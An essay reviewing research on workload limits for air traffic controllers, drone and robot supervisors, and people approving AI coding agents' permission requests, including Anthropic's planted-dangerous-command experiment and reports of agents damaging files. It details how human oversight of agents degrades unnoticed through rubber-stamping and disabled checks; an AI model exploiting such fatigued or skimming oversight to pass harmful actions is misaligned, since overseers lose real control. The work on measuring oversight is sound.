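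Going "back to basics" means giving up efficiency to make every aircraft safe. In restricted airspace, the retired controllers preferred to put aircraft at different altitudes, which kept them separated with little monitoring. If that was impossible, they used turns, and after that speed changes and spacing. A controller can start working this way within seconds, but has to notice the need and still be able to see a simple solution, an ability that high workload impairs. The Maastricht controllers considered preparation the most effective strategy. When the retired controllers expected a storm, they set up standard flows of traffic and worked more cautiously before it arrived.

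A sudden event leaves no time for that. Controllers might then borrow space from a neighbouring sector, but usually only after trying many other options. As a last resort, managers can stop departures bound for the area, but aircraft already on their way will continue to arrive.

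## Do people supervising several uncrewed vehicles break down in the same way?

A person supervising several drones, missiles or robots has much the same problem as an air traffic controller. Vehicles need attention at unpredictable times, and the operator can work through only one difficult problem at a time. But software steers the vehicles while the operator changes plans and approves actions, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. In experiments, performance got worse beyond a certain number of vehicles, but researchers tested too few group sizes to show whether it fell suddenly. They learned more about how operators fail. Often, the operator doesn't notice that a vehicle needs attention.

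### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to decide where to send each one. Each operator supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every two or four minutes, depending on the condition.

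With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that performance dropped at both paces, and that the time operators spent on tasks had reached its maximum by then.

The decline between 12 and 16 missiles could be the edge of a plateau, but 16 is a third more than 12, and nobody tested the numbers in between. The study also compared separate groups of about 14 people, so it doesn't show how any one operator's performance changed as missiles were added. Cummings and colleagues present the decline as the Yerkes-Dodson law in practice, but it fits the extended-U model, or an ordinary queue, just as well.

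They also find it remarkable that air traffic studies show a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the number of vehicles means little without knowing how much work each one leaves to the person. Homola's participants resolved about 94 per cent of the conflicts among 60 aircraft when software found the conflicts for them. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, judged that one person could feasibly control two robots driving off-road. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed experiments with drones and found a similar spread, from two vehicles when the operator had to manage both the flying and the payload to twelve when the vehicles were self-flying missiles.

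### Two to eight robots

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the same twelve people with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which they used to fetch objects from a maze. Participants sent a robot to an object, found a city on a map (a stand-in for identifying the object on camera) and then directed the robot to an exit. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robots still inside. Participants scored a point for each object they fetched and lost one for each robot destroyed.

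The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although the extra objects tended to lie deeper in the maze. Teams of six or eight also lost clearly more robots than teams of two or four, which Crandall and Cummings interpret as a drop in performance between four and six robots. Based on both results, they put the best team size between four and six.

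The team was still finding more objects when it began to lose more robots, so the object count alone would have shown only improvement. The scoring allowed this trade because it penalized a lost robot no more than a missed object. An air traffic controller can't accept a loss of separation in exchange for a quicker arrival.

The deadline may also explain the jump in losses. Operators lost robots because they misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city, or because they sent too many into the maze near the end. These planning mistakes all cause losses at the same moment, when time runs out. Without a deadline, the same mistakes might have produced a more gradual increase in losses.

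The participants adapted to load much as controllers do. With two robots, they micromanaged, changing routes whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly. With more, they set goals and left the robots alone for longer. They also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the number of robots grew. This decline might have served as an early sign of trouble, but Crandall and Cummings could only estimate it afterwards, by simulating what the best choices would have been.

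### Busy 70 per cent of the time

Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance declines significantly once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and suggested using this figure to decide how many staff a system needs. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace the idea to air traffic control, where Schmidt in 1978 used simulations to measure how long tasks took and put the times into a queueing model. The average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 per cent.

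In the simple queue described earlier, delay grows ever more steeply as utilisation rises, with no sudden jump at 70 per cent or anywhere else. On that model, a limit of 70 per cent is a judgement about how much delay is acceptable, and it could reasonably be 60 per cent for urgent work or 80 per cent for work that can wait.

Utilisation is also hard to measure. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) defines it as the share of time an operator spends actively engaged in a task, including noticing and thinking. But the study's software recorded cursor movements and use of the controls. These records showed which drone an operator was dealing with, but not when the operator had worked out what was going on. If a system misses some of the thinking, an operator recorded as 70 per cent busy may have much less than 30 per cent of their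 time to spare.

An average can hide a great deal too. As Lee, Kolling and Lewis point out, 70 per cent of 20 minutes could be 14 minutes of work and a 6-minute break, or two rounds of 7 minutes' work and 3 minutes' break. They tested whether such patterns matter by having 28 people from a university set the speed of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Breaks of 8 to 30 seconds alternated with longer periods of work, and the researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break. It began as low as 33 per cent and climbed to 90 per cent before the next break. The chance of an error rose in a straight line:

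Chance of error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

The line gives an error rate of 28 per cent at 33 per cent utilisation, 33 per cent at 70 per cent utilisation and 36 per cent at 90 per cent utilisation. The error rate rises gradually, with no sign of a step at 70 per cent utilisation.

I would be wrong to call this a refutation, though.

The pace of work was the same throughout, so higher utilisation meant only that more time had passed since the break. The experiment therefore tested the effect of going without rest more than the effect of pressure. The participants were also beginners with five minutes' training. They made mistakes on more than a quarter of tasks even at the lowest levels of utilisation, so they had no steady good performance that could break down.

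In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) tested 74 people supervising a mix of vehicles and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation made its predictions more accurate. The study supports the general idea that busy operators neglect vehicles, but not a threshold at any particular level of workload.

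The 70 per cent rule also does not account for how operators adapt to load. The imagined controller was already busy 75 per cent of the time by mid-morning, but could still have handled twice as many aircraft by switching to a less demanding method. The rule is a sensible way to allow for slack when planning staff numbers, but it would often be wrong as an alarm for a particular operator.

### Neglect time and capacity

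Another way to estimate a limit starts from the vehicles. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich proposed that the number of identical, independent vehicles one person can control is:

Capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to four others, so the capacity is five. But five drones would keep the operator busy every second, and the formula assumes that each drone needs attention at exactly the right moment and that the operator notices at once.

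Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the interaction time:

Capacity = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't realised that this one needs help. The table applies invented waiting times to the same drones.

| Assumption | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 240 / 60 + 1 | 5 |
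| 20 seconds in a queue | 240 / (60 + 20) + 1 | 4 |
| The same queue, plus 40 seconds unnoticed | 240 / (60 + 20 + 40) + 1 | 3 |

The revised formula is rough. An operator wastes time by overlooking a problem, but not while a drone waits in a queue, because the operator is then working on another drone and the formula has already counted that work. Waiting times also depend on the number of drones, so a figure measured with four may not apply to three or eight. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result only as an upper limit.

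Crandall and Cummings checked both versions against their maze experiment. The original formula gave a higher capacity when the measurements came from larger robot teams, because operators with more robots left each one alone for longer. Its estimates were in the right range only with data from teams of six or eight robots. The version with waiting time gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low.

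Neglect time is supposed to describe the robot, but it partly reflects the operator's working method, which changes with load. This is a serious problem for measuring margin in advance, because measurements from a quiet session underestimate what the operator could do by adapting, just as they would with a controller.

### Problems the operator didn't notice

To measure the waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. If a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, the researchers counted that time as lost awareness.

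Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. The measure may overstate lost awareness, because it would count an operator who sat still and thought about a problem as unaware of it. Even so, the large gap suggests that a queueing model of these operators would leave out most of the delay.

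Including the waits reduced the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four displays people used. One display highlighted periods on a timeline when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested moving a deadline. This gave operators early warning of overload, but in the harder session it led them to fixate on improving the future schedule. They lost track of what the drones were doing and then faced several long queues late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell estimated that these operators could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

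Only three people used each display, so another group might have done better with it. But the result is a reminder that a warning takes some of the operator's attention.

The experiment can't show the shape of a breakdown, because everyone had four drones and there were only two levels of difficulty.

### Missed exceptions

Controllers give most instructions themselves, so when they fall behind, pilots wait and call again. A drone supervisor may have little to do until something unusual happens, and can then fail by missing an exception, a case in which the software needs correcting. For example, operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study sometimes forgot to order an attack and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area.

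How often this happens may depend on whether the software proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval (management by consent) or goes ahead unless the operator objects in time (management by exception). Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which management by consent gave better performance and awareness with up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell found the smallest loss of capacity with management by exception, when the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Management by consent keeps operators involved but gives them more decisions to make as the number of vehicles grows.

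Operators who are asked to approve software's proposals may not check them. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, also described in the review, operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones. They got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and under higher levels of automation the drones attacked more things that weren't targets.

An operator who approves everything the software proposes works quickly, keeps the queue short and has low utilisation. This operator would count as safe under the 70 per cent rule, and a colleague would see none of the late replies and repeated calls that are signs of overload in a controller. The operator might be checking less to adapt to load, or might trust the software too much at any load. Response times alone can't distinguish the two. A better test would be to insert a few wrong proposals and count how many the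 operator catches.

Sometimes the time allowed is too short for anyone. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In automatic mode, operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision, so they could have failed even with a single aircraft to consider. According to Cummings and colleagues, 15 seconds was not enough to rule out the false targets known to appear on Patriot screens or to settle whether an aircraft was friendly.

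Newer systems may make exceptions harder to catch. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that AI agents which adapt and delegate work to one another give their supervisors more to watch and less time to intervene. Their review covers methods of testing the agents and does not measure how well people supervise them.

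Few of these experiments looked for warning signs before a failure. In *Detection of operator performance breakdown in a multitask environment*, Yoo noted that nobody had yet defined breakdown scientifically or demonstrated it, and set out to produce it and find an objective way to detect it. Such a method could show when automation should take over.

Another group of researchers did try to predict failures, using a model that estimated from eye movements and the time available, moment by moment, when an operator would fail to keep a drone out of a hazard area. When the system alerted operators to the threat at those moments, damage to the drones was half what it was without alerts. But the alerts also showed operators where the danger was, which may be the main reason they helped. Comparing them with alerts given at random times, or for every hazard, would have shown how much the prediction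 contributed.

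## Would overload in overseeing AI agents give warning?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files and run commands. It can look at the results and choose its next step. Most research on overseeing agents concerns coding agents, which write and test software. Their overseers have much in common with drone operators. But someone might notice a drone that an inattentive operator has left circling, whereas an agent's work can carry on as usual while an inattentive overseer keeps clicking "approve".

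### The overseer's job

The overseer reads what the agent has produced, answers its requests for permission (to run a command that deletes a folder, for example) and steps in when the agent goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the overseer is often also the agent's user, who is trying to get a job done while checking that each step is safe.

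Many developers now do this for several agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly work this way, and most ran two to four sessions at a time. They had started extra sessions to fill the time spent waiting for one agent, but these soon took up their attention too. One developer with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others forgot what they had told an agent to do, or found that one had stopped long ago to ask a question.

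Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while an attentive person reads 20 to 40. Even one agent working without a break would write at least three times as fast as its overseer could read. Overseers therefore have to choose what to check well before they are overloaded, and others can't easily see what they skip.

### A longer queue or a quicker look

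Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit of review as a simple inequality. If *V* is the number of items that arrive in an hour, *L* the time a proper review of each one takes and *C* the reviewer's available time, the reviewer can keep up only while:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Past that limit, the reviewer has to leave some items waiting or spend less time on each. The table compares the results using invented figures. One item in 20 contains an error. A proper review takes three minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. If the reviewer hurries, the share of errors caught falls in proportion to the time spent on each item.

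| Items per hour | Left waiting after an hour at three minutes each | Minutes per item if nothing waits | Errors caught per hour if nothing waits | Errors missed per hour if nothing waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A reviewer who sticks to three minutes an item builds up a visible queue, but one who hurries does not. The hurried reviewer finishes three times as many items an hour and catches the same number of errors, but misses eleven times as many. The share of items rejected falls from 4 per cent to 1.3 per cent, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the agents had improved.

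Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and detection may not fall in proportion to review time. But patent offices provide some evidence that review gets worse when it is hurried. Examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. According to research that Naito cites, they then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

Two other papers make similar arguments without measuring reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if people review every action to the same depth, then as agents produce more, eventually reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the checks. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than anyone can verify them, approval continues only as a formality.

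Naito also calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. This calculation is for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work. A company, however, decides how many agents it runs, so it can keep the load below the limit if it knows the limit.

### The case for an unannounced failure

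Other people can often tell when controllers are adapting to load, and controllers eventually run out of quicker methods because each aircraft needs at least a few instructions. But someone overseeing AI agents can always approve the next request in a second without reading it, so nothing forces them to stop when their review becomes too shallow to catch serious errors.

The record doesn't show that point either, because careful and careless approvals look the same apart from the time they took. Any harm may come much later. A program that handles refunds wrongly might run for months before a customer complains, and by then nobody would connect the fault with an approval given on a busy afternoon.

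Controllers also have an alarm that compares the distance between two aircraft with a fixed minimum. Software tests are the nearest equivalent for code, but they cover only the problems somebody thought to test for, and no instrument measures whether a program does what its user wanted.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before it lets a particular failure through. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who has to check an AI system's security alerts. It argues that under high load, the technician's attention narrows and real alerts go unseen "with no outward sign". Both arguments are plausible, but neither group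 measured reviewers as their load increased.

### The case for warning

Unlike aircraft, agents can usually wait. A coding agent that has asked for permission can sit idle until it gets an answer, and little is lost except time. An overseer struggling with six agents can pause four of them at once, and so could still act on a warning sign that came only a minute before breakdown.

Pausing an agent does not always prevent harm. The pause might itself cause harm if the agent keeps a website running, and it cannot undo a deletion that the overseer has already approved. The overseer also has to be willing to pause. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed worried about "wasting my agent's time", and someone with a deadline may prefer to approve actions faster.

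The other advantage is that software can log each request, the answer and the time between them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load gets too high, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers, without relying on reviewers to notice that they are tired.

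The time spent on each request is probably the most promising routine measure, because hurrying necessarily reduces it. But a short time doesn't always mean that the reviewer hurried. Two seconds is plenty for a command that lists the files in a folder but far too little for one that deletes a database, and reviewers get faster with practice. A manager would have to compare the times the same reviewer spends on similar requests, and know how quickly that reviewer can answer them properly.

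Conklin and colleagues propose estimating load from the surroundings instead. On a submarine, the system would treat more than 15 nearby vessels, or a torpedo in the water, as a sign that the technician has little attention to spare, and would pass on fewer minor alerts. For a developer, the number of open sessions might serve the same purpose. Conklin and colleagues describe the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing. This kind of estimate would measure taskload, so, like a traffic count, it would miss differences in how people cope.

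### What people do with permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither figure by itself shows carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

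Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. They may think a plan deserves more attention than a single command, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. We can't tell from the approval rate which of these reasons applies.

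Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. About 17 per cent of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

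This is the most direct evidence that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, but their performance doesn't seem to have fallen from a steady, high level, since five in six testers missed the danger even when fresh. The decline could come from tiredness, habit or learning that requests were nearly always safe. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether any individual's performance dropped suddenly. They also don't show the effect of pace, because the number of earlier requests doesn't measure how many arrive each minute.

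The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, low stakes alone don't easily explain the gap between 5 and 17 per cent, since the stakes were the same throughout.

A manager who watched only the approval rate would not have noticed the decline. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a fall in detection from 17 to 5 per cent raises the approval rate by about 0.01 percentage points.

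Some overseers stop reviewing requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests turned off. This is a drastic way to reduce load, but unlike careless clicking, it leaves a clear record in the software's settings.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. Like the records of controllers' errors, the reports leave out uneventful sessions, so they can't show how often such problems lead to damage.

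### Confident misses without overload

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reviewers can miss even when they aren't pushed to their limit. In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed an automatic check in two others, and code with a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. The instructions explained that passing the check didn't guarantee that the code was right.

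Participants easily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. These misses aren't evidence of overload, because each person supervised one agent. A confident overseer with a manageable load can still let most hidden errors through, much as controllers can lose track of an aircraft in light traffic. A study of overload needs to measure how often overseers miss errors at a manageable load before attributing any misses to overload.

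The experiment also tested several possible warning signs. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't differ between caught and missed defects, and eye movements weren't a reliable sign either. Time on task was much more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of that gap may be the time it took to fix the defect. Participants who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitor that treated pauses in typing as inattention might therefore flag the most careful reviewers.

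Asking people how thoroughly they had checked gave better warning of missed defects than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the defect. But they gave the ratings afterwards, when finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Differences between people's usual ratings meant little, so a supervisor would have to compare each overseer's ratings with that person's past ones.

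Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. If the effect is real, a long run of good work from an agent would make an overseer less careful without causing any feeling of strain.

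### More agents at once

Long and colleagues gave 16 developers two sets of six small programming tasks, with 20 minutes for each set. The developers did one set with ParallelPilot, a tool that plans the work and shows on one screen which agents need attention, and the other with an ordinary coding assistant.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
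| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

With the tool, developers ran about one more agent, completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute and felt less strain. They didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. Better displays can therefore help people notice when a vehicle needs attention, which is one of the main problems in drone supervision, but they don't necessarily help people judge or correct the work.

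The study didn't test whether the extra agents caused more errors. Developers didn't have to review the code, and the researchers only checked that each completed task matched an actual change in it. Developers could also choose how many agents to run, so nobody had to exceed their limit. In a real job, developers might put the saved effort into more careful review or into running still more agents, which would use up the margin the tool had created.

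A survey gives a first hint that workers can have too many AI tools. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, studied 1,488 American workers at large companies. According to Isarta's *Brain Fry*, workers with one AI tool rated their productivity at 3.3 on a five-point scale, those with two at 3.8, those with three at 4.1 and those with four or more at 3.7. Fortune (2026) reports that work requiring close oversight of AI was associated with 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload.

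The survey also links fatigue to mistakes. About 14 per cent of workers reported what the researchers call brain fry, a mental fog with headaches and slower decisions. According to a summary by Particle News, they made 11 per cent more minor errors and 39 per cent more major ones than other workers. These are workers' own accounts at one point in time, so the mistakes might have caused some of the fatigue, or a badly organised job might have caused both. The comparison involving workers with four or more tools covers only productivity, so it doesn't show whether they made more errors. The drop from 4.1 to 3.7 also compares different people, some of whom may have had more tools because they had more work.

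### A limit built from assumptions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when software decides which of an agent's actions to pass to a person. Passing on more actions exposes more dangers to human review, but it also tires the reviewer. In the model, a reviewer catches every danger up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20 per cent:

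Reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, reliability starts to fall after 25 reviews and reaches its minimum after 65. Turan applied this rule to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
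|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, the reviewer lets fewer dangerous actions through when the software shows them only some of the actions. This is because a harmless request early in the day uses up attention that the reviewer might need for a dangerous one later. But the assumptions guarantee some effect of this kind. A reviewer with a capacity of 125 would catch every danger by seeing every action, so the safest share to show them would be 100 per cent.

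Turan's study had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, was the only person to label the dangerous actions, and used three language-model personas to estimate how much reviewers would disagree. The model therefore can't show whether people fail suddenly, and Turan leaves a study of real reviewers to future work. The model also assumes that reviewers start by catching 100 per cent of dangerous actions, which is doubtful because Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. It leaves out recovery during breaks, although one of the brain fry researchers told Isarta that the fog goes away when people take one.

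If reviewers' reliability falls at all with the number of reviews, each unnecessary request lowers it, so their attention is worth saving. How many requests to remove depends on how reliability changes as reviews increase, which has to be measured in people.

### Planted errors

Planted errors measure detection directly, because the researchers know in advance what a good reviewer should catch. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known failures into the normal stream of work. They also suggest working out the right answers to past cases with plenty of time, then comparing them with what reviewers decide under their usual load. The difference would show how much the working conditions worsen reviewers' decisions.

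Planted errors are less useful as a moment-by-moment alarm. Suppose an overseer answers 200 requests a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, making four a day, or 20 in a working week. If detection fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the overseer would catch about 8 in a week instead of 16. That drop would be clear by the end of the week, but not after one day. Planted errors could establish in advance how many agents someone can safely oversee, while review times could give a more immediate warning.

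### A study that could decide

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. None of the studies described here increased the number of agents step by step while counting the errors that people missed. A suitable experiment would give experienced overseers a number of agents they could comfortably handle, then add more until they failed, counting missed errors at each step.

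Researchers could replay recorded requests from real agents, with each agent adding one request a minute and the mix of easy and hard requests staying the same. If a careful answer takes 10 seconds, three agents keep a participant busy half the time, six keep them busy all the time, and eight require a third more time than is available. Participants would work with each number of agents from three to eight, in short sessions of equal length. Some would start with few agents and others with many, to separate the effect of load from the effects of practice and tiredness.

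In half of the sessions, participants would have to complete fixed checks before answering each request. In the rest, they could review requests as they liked but would have to keep the queue short. The researchers would record the length of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that participants caught. Every few minutes, participants would rate their workload and how thoroughly they were checking.

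| Result as agents increase | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With fixed checks, the queue grows and detection stays high | Overload is visible, and pausing agents can prevent errors |
| Without fixed checks, review time and detection fall together | Performance declines gradually, and review time could give warning |
| Review time falls first, then detection drops steeply | Breakdown is abrupt, but there may be time to act |
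| Detection falls while the queue, review time and ratings barely change | Failure is unannounced |

A second group of participants could test whether people can use these measures as a warning. They would watch the measures live, without seeing the results for planted errors, and pause agents when they thought an overseer was close to the limit. The measures would be useful if these pauses prevented more errors than the same number of pauses at random times. Counting the pauses made when the overseer was coping well would give the false alarm rate, which the interviews with controllers couldn't provide.

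The main difficulty is that the test needs many planted errors. With 20 at each level, a fall from 16 caught to 10 is roughly the smallest change in one person's results that could be distinguished from chance. If one request in 20 contains an error, each level needs 400 requests, and all six levels take about eight hours per person. Real dangers are probably much rarer, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. At one error in 200 requests, the same test would take about 80 hours per person. Researchers could instead give many people a few rare errors each, as Anthropic did, but then they wouldn't have the individual curves needed to see whether anyone fails suddenly.
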